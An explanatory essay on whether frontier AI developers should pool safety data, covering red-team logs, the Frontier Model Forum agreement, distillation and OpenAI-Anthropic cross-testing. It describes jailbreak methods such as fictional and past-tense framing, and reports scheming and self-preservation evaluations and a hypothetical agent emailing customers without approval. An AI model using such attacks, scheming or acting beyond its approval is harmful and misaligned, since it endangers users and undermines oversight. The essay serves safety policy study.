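# Should frontier AI developers pool safety training data and incident records?

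## What would be pooled, and why firms keep it to themselves

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each spends a good deal on making its models safe to release. That work produces safety training data, which is used to teach a model to behave well, and incident records, which describe cases where a model behaved badly. The companies compete for the same customers and mostly keep both in-house. Pooling would mean exchanging some of this material among a limited set of firms, under agreed rules about who sees it and how they may use it. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on what the material is.

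### How a text predictor learns to decline

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds it a large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed many facts but doesn't respond to requests in a consistent way. It may answer a question or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. If a user asks for help with a burglary, it produces whatever continuation its training text makes likely.

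Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. It turns the model into a product by shaping how it answers and what it declines. Usually the developer first trains the model to imitate example answers. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The judge may be a paid annotator or another AI model working from a written list of principles, a method called constitutional AI.

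Safety is one of several aims of post-training, and developers work on it in a loop. Testers attack the model to find where it fails, staff write training examples to address those failures, the developer retrains the model, and the testers attack it again. After release, users and customers find failures that the testers missed. Some safety work happens earlier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes efforts to filter toxic text out of pre-training data, as well as research suggesting that leaving it in can make the bad behavior easier to remove later. But most of the material that firms might pool comes from the post-training loop.

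### Four kinds of record

A preference record holds a prompt, two or more answers, and a judgment of which is better. In an invented example, a tenant writes that the landlord has shut off the heating and asks how to get into the locked boiler room. One answer explains how to force the door. The annotator prefers the other, which explains how to reach the city's emergency repair line. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a record holds the choice but not the reason, so a rival would learn very little from a single one.

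Thousands of these choices would tell a rival more. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2024) describes a way to recover the reasons behind them. A language model proposes plain-English principles that would explain the choices, and the principles are then tested by how many of the original judgments a model can reproduce from them alone. Clifford and colleagues tried this on three public datasets. Lists of thirty principles recovered about 65% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50% by chance, so the choices do reveal the rules, but only roughly. The results also depended heavily on how the principles were applied, since a language model and a simple majority vote using the same list agreed only 73% of the time. A company's own safety data might reveal more, because its annotators follow one policy, while public datasets mix the preferences of unrelated people. In any case,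 a rival doesn't need to recover the rules, because it can train on the choices directly.

Red-team logs record deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and the model's replies. Suppose a tester asks how to disable the smoke alarms in an apartment block and the model declines. The tester rewrites the request as dialogue for a play and, on the fourth try, gets usable steps. The log records each wording of the request, the model version and a label, "partial success, property safety". The purpose of sharing the log is to show competitors an attack worth trying on their own models. But it also shows them that fictional framing can get past this company's refusals, and how the company categorizes harms.

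Those categories vary between datasets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets and concluded that the makers' choices determine what counts as harm. Among public datasets, AdvBench treats an output as harmful if it breaks whatever safety constraints the model has, while HarmBench uses a fixed list of harms such as violence and self-harm. Because one firm may record a successful attack where another would see an acceptable answer, logs pooled from several firms would need to be translated into common definitions of harm before anyone could count anything in them.

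A refusal example pairs a prompt with the refusal or partial answer that the developer wants. If a prompt asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, for instance, the desired answer names the combinations to avoid and what to do after exposure, but leaves out quantities. A single pair is hardly a secret, since anyone can send the prompt to the public model and read the reply. But the whole collection shows which requests the company thought worth covering and which it didn't. That information is useful to a competitor and even more useful to an attacker.

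Incident records describe harmful or unintended events, their circumstances and, where known, their cause. In an invented example, an AI agent with access to a retailer's email account sends 340 customers a refund offer that nobody approved. The record includes the retailer's name, the model version, the cause (a confirmation step that lapsed when the agent resumed an interrupted session), the fifty minutes it took for anyone to notice, and the fix. A rival could learn from it who one of the developer's customers is, how part of the product works and where it is weak. The record would be even more useful to the retailer's lawyers if the retailer sued. If an employee had caught the messages before they went out, the same record would describe a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

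### Publishing, pooling, reporting and responding

People use "sharing" loosely for several different acts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates three of them in its 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is continuous, goes in every direction among the participants, and is meant for learning and prevention. Pooling is a form of information sharing. Incident reporting starts only when an event crosses a defined threshold, and it goes one way, typically from a company to an authority and usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage during the event, and is mainly done by the company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff.

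Publishing differs from all three because the publisher gives up control over who reads the material and what they do with it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an assessment of company pledges, strictly separates publishing from sharing. It gives a company credit for sharing information only if the information is not public knowledge and was not passed on through a commercial partnership.

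The right way to share a record depends on what kind of record it is. A working jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to decline, helps attackers if a company publishes it and helps other developers if they get it privately. Its danger is therefore a reason not to publish it, but hardly an argument against pooling. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses are better suited to voluntary sharing than to compulsory reporting. It adds that companies would reasonably share less if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. That is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who are the companies that a broad reporting duty would bind.

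### What firms would gain

Duplicated work is the most obvious waste. In *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a research scientist at a vehicle manufacturer complains that rival driverless cars circle the San Francisco Bay Area recording the same streets. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when AI companies keep safety work private, each needs its own copy of every research team. But the post also says that a team that has done the work itself probably understands it better, and may build it into the product more carefully, than a team that received it from another company.

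A second reason to pool is that models share weaknesses. Developers train on overlapping text by similar methods, and an attack that works on one model often works on others. If a company finds such an attack and patches its own product without telling its competitors, their users remain exposed until the competitors find it too.

Pooling incident records could help companies recognize patterns in rare failures. Suppose a certain failure occurs at each of six companies once every two years on average, independently. In a given year, a single company has about a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, which is roughly the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. The six together have about an 80% chance. Driverless-car research gives some idea of how much missing rare cases can hurt performance. Sandhaus and colleagues cite a test in which object-detection systems with too few unusual road scenes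 in their training data fell to 12.8% on a standard measure of how many objects they find. The benefit of pooling depends on companies describing incidents in a way that lets somebody match the cases, which is far from guaranteed because they label harm so differently.

### Why mutual gain is not enough

Suppose a set of refusal examples costs 10 units of money to make and is worth 8 to each of three firms. A firm that made it alone would lose 2, so no firm makes it, even though it would be worth 24 to the three together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 3.33 and gains 4.67 overall.

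This is a small collective-action problem: everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each expects to do better by holding back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, argued that AI safety as a whole could take this form, with each company tempted to trim its safety work so as to ship sooner. Making and sharing safety datasets jointly was among the remedies they proposed, provided the firms could do it within antitrust law. In their model a firm cooperates when

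p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here p is the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that the others will cooperate. The firm gets a if everyone cooperates, b if it cooperates alone, c if it holds back while the others cooperate, and d if nobody does. Treat the other two firms as a single partner that either pays its share or doesn't, and the example gives these payoffs to the remaining firm:

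| | Dataset open to everyone | Pool open only to firms that pay | Paying firms only, and sharing costs this firm 3 in lost edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay (a) | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| This firm pays alone (b) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the other two pay (c) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody pays (d) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm joins if p is above | never joins | 30% | 55% |

If the dataset is open to everyone, a firm does better by not paying for it, whether or not the others pay. Limiting access to firms that pay prevents free riding, and a firm should then join if it thinks the others are at least modestly likely to join. This is a reason to prefer pools to publication whether or not the content is dangerous.

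The last column adds competition. Suppose this firm leads the field in safety and would lose 3 in business by letting rivals see how it decides what to allow. It would then join only if it were fairly sure it could trust its partners. If the loss reaches 4.67, the firm gains nothing by joining, even if it trusts them completely. The rivals could in principle pay it to join, since they would win some of the business it loses. But only the firm knows the true size of the loss, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

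These numbers make pooling look better than it is in one respect, because frontier developers can afford to make most of their safety data alone, and do. If the dataset were worth 12 to each firm, all three would build it, spending a total of 30 on data that could be built once for 10. Pooling would then save each firm 6.67, but losing competitive advantage worth more than that would still prevent it.

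Askell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such models. In practice, companies can cooperate partially, and those that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a partner who cheats, which makes cooperation easier than in a single-round model. Outside parties can also give companies reason to trust each other. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect plants and exchange practices, with the chemical industry's weaker Responsible Care program. They suggest that the nuclear body may do better because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

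### What the lost edge consists of

Nobody has measured that loss for an AI developer, and the closest evidence is the driverless-car study. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations, half of them in the conventional car industry and half in specialized autonomous driving, about why companies so rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. All twelve saw the benefits of sharing. The obstacles that earlier research had stressed, such as privacy and file size, also turned out to be less serious than that research suggested. Companies already blur faces and have ways of handling huge files, and the researchers regard such worries partly as excuses.

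The real objection was that the data reveal how a company works, including how it defines safety. One engineer's team had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because cyclists end up there after serious collisions, and anyone who received the selected clips could infer the method. The format and labels hint at the design of the machine-learning system, and some recordings come from prototypes with unannounced sensors. A collection of the images on which a model failed shows its current faults. Crash data also raise questions of liability, since many of the rare events involve drivers doing something illegal.

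Firms also keep their data to themselves because it is expensive to produce. One company had brought its labeling in-house and employed 600 to 700 people to do it, all in the United States. A head of research told the interviewers that "the data is the new gold" because whoever finds the solution first gets to market first.

These are the beliefs of twelve people whom the researchers reached through personal contacts, all with a Western view of the industry, and the study did not check the beliefs against any actual loss of business. Some of them look exaggerated. One engineer said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," and many interviewees did think their own company led in some part of the work. They may each have been right about a different part. If they were wrong, the lost advantage in the worked example is partly imaginary, and Askell and colleagues' least demanding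 remedy, correcting mistaken beliefs about what firms lose by cooperating, would help somewhat.

Red-team logs and incident records expose an AI developer's failure modes and liability in much the same way that driving records expose a car company's. Sharing preference data and refusal examples is probably riskier than sharing driving records, because text records work with any company's model, while driving records depend on one company's cameras and their placement. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies share dangerous road scenarios on a common simulator but withhold how their own systems handle them. AI developers could similarly pool attack prompts and withhold their models' replies, which would protect much of the sensitive information and still let every firm test its own models.

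Reputation also matters, and the evidence for this comes from AI companies, though it is thin. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls holding back safety research for commercial gain "safety hoarding". Possible motives include wanting to be known as the only safe developer, getting a head start if regulation tightens, and avoiding the embarrassment of publishing a problem without a solution, or a solution that the company finds too expensive to use. The writer is confident that companies keep some safety research private but much less confident about why, and lack of time to write up results may explain most of it. One former OpenAI employee recalled resistance to publishing work on extreme risks, but a current one said that most such work there is published. An Anthropic researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish". All of this evidence concerns research papers,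 and a company that publishes papers freely might still keep its data private.

One reader objected to the post, arguing that corporate customers pay for a model that doesn't embarrass them but have little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of catastrophe, because that risk falls on everybody whichever supplier they choose. If so, a company gives up almost nothing by sharing what it knows about preventing catastrophes, and the secrets worth guarding concern everyday reliability. The writer replied that knowledge about preventing catastrophes is hard to separate from knowledge about reliability. An AI agent that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorized tasks would alarm both a safety researcher and a purchasing manager, and the data that stopped it would be worth money.

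## What the labs already exchange

The largest AI developers have tried to share knowledge about preventing catastrophes without sharing knowledge about everyday reliability, though the two may be hard to separate. Since March 2025, they have had an agreement to exchange information only about the gravest risks from their models. Some of them have since begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's products. Hardly any of this amounts to pooling training data, although one clause of the agreement comes close.

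### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up secure channels for sharing safety information. Amazon and Meta joined the following May. At first, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and reports on malicious users that OpenAI had published, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' technical experts and lawyers what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they needed. All six firms had signed the agreement by the end of March 2025.

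The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and the information may include who made them and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously. A firm that finds its newest model unexpectedly good at one of these can warn the others to test for it before their own models reach the same level.

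Most of a developer's safety material falls outside these categories. Red-team logs fit best, since a log of successful attacks is a list of vulnerabilities. Preference data and refusal examples aren't included. If an AI agent emailed a retailer's customers a refund offer nobody had approved, the incident probably wouldn't qualify either, unless an attack caused it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams building fixes for the same few risks and spares them from having to read many reports that lack context. A short list is also easier for six legal departments to approve.

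The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information, and the Forum lists nine permitted uses. A firm may use the information to detect threats and profile attackers, monitor its systems for misuse, find and fix vulnerabilities in them, and plan its responses to incidents. It may also use it to strengthen its defenses against known attacks, design safety evaluations, do safety research and write internal safety policies. The ninth use is developing models safely, which includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning "to address known safety gaps". Synthetic data is training material that a model writes, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, targeted set of examples.

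### Training data made from a shared attack

This ninth use is the nearest thing in force to pooled safety training data. In a hypothetical case, testers at one developer discover that their model gives dangerous chemistry advice when the request looks like a damaged document in need of repair. They send forty working prompts to the other members. A second developer tries them on its own model, and eleven succeed. It then has a model write several thousand variations, on different subjects and in different languages, and pairs each with the reply it wants. Some of the variations are harmless requests with helpful replies, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse all document repair. The second developer fine-tunes its model on the set and tests it on variations it kept out of the training.

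The companies have exchanged only the forty prompts, not the replies each wants its model to give, so every member still pays to build its own training set. The exchange saves members the work of finding the attack, which may be the hard part when the attack is ingenious. For ordinary refusals, the prompts are easy to find and most of the expense is in writing and checking thousands of good replies, so the agreement would save very little.

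The phrase "known safety gaps" rules out using a shared jailbreak to make a product generally better, but the two uses can be hard to separate. A model that follows instructions hidden in a damaged document is unsafe and also serves a law firm poorly if the firm processes documents from strangers, so fixing the flaw also improves the product. Presumably the recipient's own staff decide what counts as a safety use, and a rival would find it very hard to check from outside, because fine-tuning leaves no visible mark of which examples were used.

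Limiting the pool to members doesn't end free riding, because sharing is voluntary and a member can read everything and send nothing. Free riding may be less of a problem for jailbreaks than for other material, since the sender has already found them for its own purposes and passing them on takes little extra work. A firm also has some reason to want its rivals' models patched, because a disaster caused by one company's model would lead regulators to act against all of them. Neither reason would persuade a firm to share a refusal dataset that was expensive to make.

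### What the Forum has reported

The main account of the first year is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. It lists security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols among the things members have shared. A repository is probably a collection of attacks that engineers can run against a model, which is much more useful than a warning that an attack exists. The safety protocols are more surprising because they are defenses, which none of the three categories obviously covers. Either the firms interpret the categories broadly or they report fixes along with the flaws.

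The Forum has also used the exchange to produce material that no single member contributed, including guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for evaluating those responses. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from a legitimate professional or an attacker. For example, a hospital microbiologist and a would-be poisoner might both ask how long a certain bacterium survives on steel. A common evaluation set lets each firm check which of these requests its model answers, without requiring every firm to set the same limits. The Forum plans to distribute more such material privately when it is too sensitive to publish.

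In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange, called the first year's results promising and said that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. It gave no examples or figures, and no one else has reported that the exchange works. The Forum also hasn't published the text of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a firm that breaks the rules on use, or whether a firm that leaves may keep what it received.

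The Forum could publish some figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker: the number of jailbreaks shared in a year, the typical time between a report and a fix, and the share of attacks that worked on more than one member's model. The last would be the most valuable, because the case for pooling red-team logs depends on models from different companies having many weaknesses in common. The Forum's members are probably the only people who can measure this overlap for current models across six developers.

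Expansion has been slow, at least in public. In February the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. As of September 10, 2026, the Forum's *Publications* list contained no announcement that the trial had begun. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. If members fix a flaw and an outside company never hears of it, an attacker can switch to that company. Smaller companies also have the fewest testers, so they would gain the most from a repository and have the least to contribute.

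### Sharing signs of copying

In 2026 some members found a new use for the channel. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely and legitimately do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, covers outsiders who use distillation to copy a model covertly, often in breach of its terms of use.

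Copiers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, because a student model can learn from it how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers, so a copier may ask the model to explain every step of a difficult problem, or submit a flawed chain of reasoning and ask for corrections. It may also have the model grade other answers and justify each grade, which reveals the standards the model applies. In a more elaborate method, the copier trains a second program to distinguish the student's answers from the original model's, then trains the student until the program can no longer do so.

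Training a student model on another model's answers passes on skills but mostly not safeguards. Someone copying a model's programming ability collects thousands of programming answers and very few refusals, so the student gets little of the safety training. The student also lacks the original developer's filters and monitors, which stay on that developer's servers. If the copier releases the student's weights publicly, users can cheaply fine-tune away any refusals it did learn.

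Copying is hard to detect because each of these methods also has innocent uses and a single company sees only part of the traffic. A copier might have 300 accounts at each of three developers, with each account asking for a few dozen worked engineering problems a day. To any one developer, this might look like a university course. If all three compared payment details, network addresses and timing, they might find that one operator runs all 900 accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts, Just Security reports. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts give identical codes, but nobody can readily recover the text from the code. Two firms can therefore compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what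 their customers write. But changing one word changes the code, so exact hashing catches only copiers who reuse their prompts word for word.

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each described large-scale attempts to copy their models, with Chinese developers as the main suspects. By April the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This sharing fits fairly easily under the agreement's "threats" heading, which already covers attackers and the routes they use.

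The exchange was limited. On June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, appeared before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US House Committee on Homeland Security. In a fairly general written statement (Meserole, 2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also asked when information that firms volunteer to the government might become public.

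Meserole was blunter in answer to a question from Representative Vince Fong. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he said the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across many companies. He said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. On countering it, he said, "We have not had a conversation". So two months after the press had described rivals uniting against copying, they were comparing evidence of it but had not discussed a joint response.

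The companies probably stop there because of antitrust law. When one describes a suspicious account to a rival, it is sharing facts. If they agreed on which accounts to ban, or on how much of a model's reasoning to hide from customers, they would be competitors agreeing on whom to serve and what to sell. Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be wary of such agreements, even when the customers involved are stealing.

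The harm from this caution is uncertain. Meserole told the subcommittee that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of comparable foreign ones and are now perhaps four to six months ahead, and he thought distillation was partly responsible. Just Security cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that show a smaller change in cyber abilities. Models that developers keep on their own servers led downloadable ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. These are different comparisons, and neither separates copying from the followers' own progress. Meserole and the Just Security writers aren't neutral about the remedy. He runs an industry body, and they contributed to a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect such exchanges. They do concede that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

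The firms have a commercial motive for the distillation exchange, since all of them lose business when their models are copied. They have a commercial motive to withhold refusal examples, so the exchange is not a sign that they are ready to pool training data. Distillation gives them another reason to hold back. Preference data and many refusal examples contain answers written by the contributor's own model, and anyone who receives a large collection of them can train on those answers, which is distillation with permission. A pool would have to leave the answers out or forbid that use, and a ban would need enforcement.

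### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, without either handing over a dataset. Both published their findings on August 27. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the aim was to understand problems that their own tests might have missed.

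OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models: o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI usually left reasoning on. It used the interface that paying customers use, but both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have blocked the test prompts.

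| What the model had to do | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a password in its instructions secret | Both scored a perfect 1.000 | o3 also scored 1.000 |
| Keep to the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Best results | o3 slightly behind, the others further back |
| Resist jailbreaks (60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises) | Strong, but weak against requests put in the past tense | o3 and o4-mini scored a little higher, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly lower |
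| Answer questions without making up facts, with no web browsing | Declined as many as 70% | o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more |
| Avoid scheming in simulated tasks | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on | o3 did well, o4-mini poorly |

Scheming here means behavior such as lying or deliberately underperforming in pursuit of a goal. The test used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, and average scheming rates stayed below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. OpenAI warned against using the scores to rank the models, because it knew its own far better than Anthropic's. It had also built the tests to be difficult, so the scores don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, since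 all the models are now several generations old.

Anthropic tended to test models in long simulated conversations set in difficult situations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, it looked for flattery of the user, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and whistleblowing, in which a model reports its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model showed extreme misalignment, and o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.

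The exercise found rather little, given its stated aim. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched the ones it was already working on, and that the strong performance of its reasoning models confirmed its own earlier results. It credited Anthropic with unfamiliar scenarios, including tests for whistleblowing and for what Anthropic labeled "Bizarre Behavior", but did not identify any serious failure that was new to it. A company has little reason to publicize such a discovery, though. Confirmation from a competitor is also useful to customers and regulators, who otherwise must rely on a developer's tests of its own product.

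The more instructive discovery was that the automated grader in OpenAI's jailbreak test misjudged some answers. One prompt came from a supposed landlord who disliked babies, old people and disabled people and wanted to know what to tell prospective tenants without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help with discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully by applying the same criteria to everyone. OpenAI's staff read many such cases and concluded that errors like this one explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader made mistakes about every model but made more about Claude, typically when a model steered the request toward something harmless instead of refusing.

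Pooling refusal examples could make a model less helpful without making it safer. Two careful companies can teach different styles of refusal, both safe, and a grader that handles one style well may penalize the other. A firm that trained on a mixture of the two and judged the result with such a grader could end up teaching its model to refuse more bluntly.

The exercise also offers slight evidence of how well red-team logs transfer between companies. To test whether models keep to a developer's instructions, OpenAI replayed, word for word, conversations that its human testers had devised against its own models. The Claude models resisted them better than o3 did, as OpenAI had expected, because the testers had been looking for weaknesses in other models. Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense transferred much better. For example, a request for effective ways to promote racism becomes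 a question about which methods were effective in the past, and the model answers as if it were teaching history. This often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and was among the best attacks on the Claude models, although o3 mostly resisted it. A general technique may therefore be more useful to a competitor than a transcript tailored to one model, though two companies and six old models are too few to settle that.

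### What cross-testing can replace

For finding faults, cross-testing is a decent substitute for pooling red-team logs. The tester doesn't have to hand over its collection of attacks or its grading methods, the other company learns where its model fails, and neither has to trust the other's account of its own product. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's argument for cross-testing, which is that there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single research team to explore them all. A tester who uses a rival's interface does send its prompts to the rival's servers, but this gives away far less than handing over a labeled archive.

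Testing each other's models is harder on a large scale. If each of the Forum's six members tested the other five, every round would take 30 sets of tests, and new models would soon make the results out of date. A common tester would need only six. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardization, and it suggested that independent bodies such as the American and British government AI institutes were especially useful for this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning their own standards body. The 2025 exercise covered only models already on sale, but the best time to find a flaw is before release. Letting a rival examine an unreleased model requires much more trust than letting it use a public one.

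A rival's test report can show a developer where its model fails, but the developer still has to write the examples that correct the fault. The tester could hand over the prompts that caused the failures, and the developer could train on them, but those prompts would then be a poor test of whether the repair had worked more generally. Companies that wanted to share the work of repair would need to exchange training material, or at least attacks that each could turn into training material, as the Forum's agreement allows.

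Of the material labs could pool, incident records are the hardest to replace with cross-testing. A simulated conversation can show that a model will take an unauthorized action under pressure, but not how often this happens to customers, how long they take to notice, or what caused it, such as a confirmation step that lapsed when a session resumed. Those facts come from actual use, and each company sees only how its own models are used.

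## Published safety datasets, and how far one firm's data helps another's model

Frontier companies keep their training examples private, so it is hard to study directly whether one developer's examples can correct a flaw in another's model. But some companies and universities have published safety data, and researchers have trained small models on it. Their results suggest that a firm would gain more from a rival's prompts than from the rival's answers.

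### From Anthropic's 2022 release to fully open models

Anthropic published the best-known early safety dataset in 2022. It contains about 170,000 comparisons by paid crowdworkers, who talked to a model and chose between two replies. One part covers helpfulness and the other harmlessness, so the dataset is usually called HH-RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Later that year Anthropic added about 39,000 red-team transcripts, also by crowdworkers.

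Other developers and academics followed with collections of their own. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, list which models wrote the answers in several of them:

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | One model with 52 billion parameters | People |
| BeaverTails | A 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early open chatbot | People |
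| SafeRLHF | Alpaca models of three sizes | People |
| UltraFeedback | Four models per prompt, drawn from 17 | An AI model |
| Chatbot Arena | 20 models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude | People |
| Intel's Orca pairs | GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B | Nobody: GPT-4's answer always counts as the better one |

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count roughly measures its size. The models in the table are long out of date, and a preference pair records the mistakes of whichever model wrote it. A current model may make none of the mistakes that a small Alpaca model made in 2023. The prompts remain more relevant because people still ask for much the same forbidden things.

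*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project, also uses Anthropic's transcripts as a test, one of five benchmarks for comparing 24 models. Most published safety tests get less use. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks released since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024.

The most complete data releases now include the models themselves. Ai2 (2026), an American nonprofit, publishes its models' training data as well as their weights. In August 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for posting models and datasets, agreed to roughly triple Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes. The largest companies are less open about their data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveyed how five of them choose values and data for alignment, but had to rely on the documentation they had released.

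In *Hugging Face + Nvidia*, Borthwick (2026), an early investor in Hugging Face, welcomed the company's acquisition by Nvidia in September. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use and also trains models. The acquisition matters little for public data, which anyone can copy to another site, but developers might hesitate to leave private safety data with a company that competes with them.

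### How a preference pair changes a model

Preference training rests on a formula for how often one answer should beat another, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score and that only the difference between scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

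Annotators record choices and not scores, so the developer has to work backward. The older way is to train a separate reward model, which assigns scores that make the recorded choices likely, and then to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and it adjusts the language model until preferred answers outscore rejected ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss:

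Loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, w (the winner) is the preferred answer and l (the loser) is the rejected answer. π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer w to prompt x, and π₀(w|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a fixed copy from before this stage of training. π(l|x) and π₀(l|x) are the same probabilities for answer l. Log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The developer sets β, often to about 0.1, to control how far the model may drift from the reference model. E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. At the start the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.69.

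Because the loss depends on ratios, it can fall without any useful change in behavior. If a model gives a short rejected answer one time in five, and training makes that answer a thousand times rarer while the preferred answer stays as likely as before, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41 with β at 0.1. A fault that users ran into every day has nearly disappeared. If the rejected answer instead came from another company's model, and this model would give it only one time in a billion, making it a thousand times rarer lowers the loss by the same amount, but no user would notice the difference. In real training, suppressing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, so a borrowed pair may still teach the model something, though often less than a pair built from its own answers.

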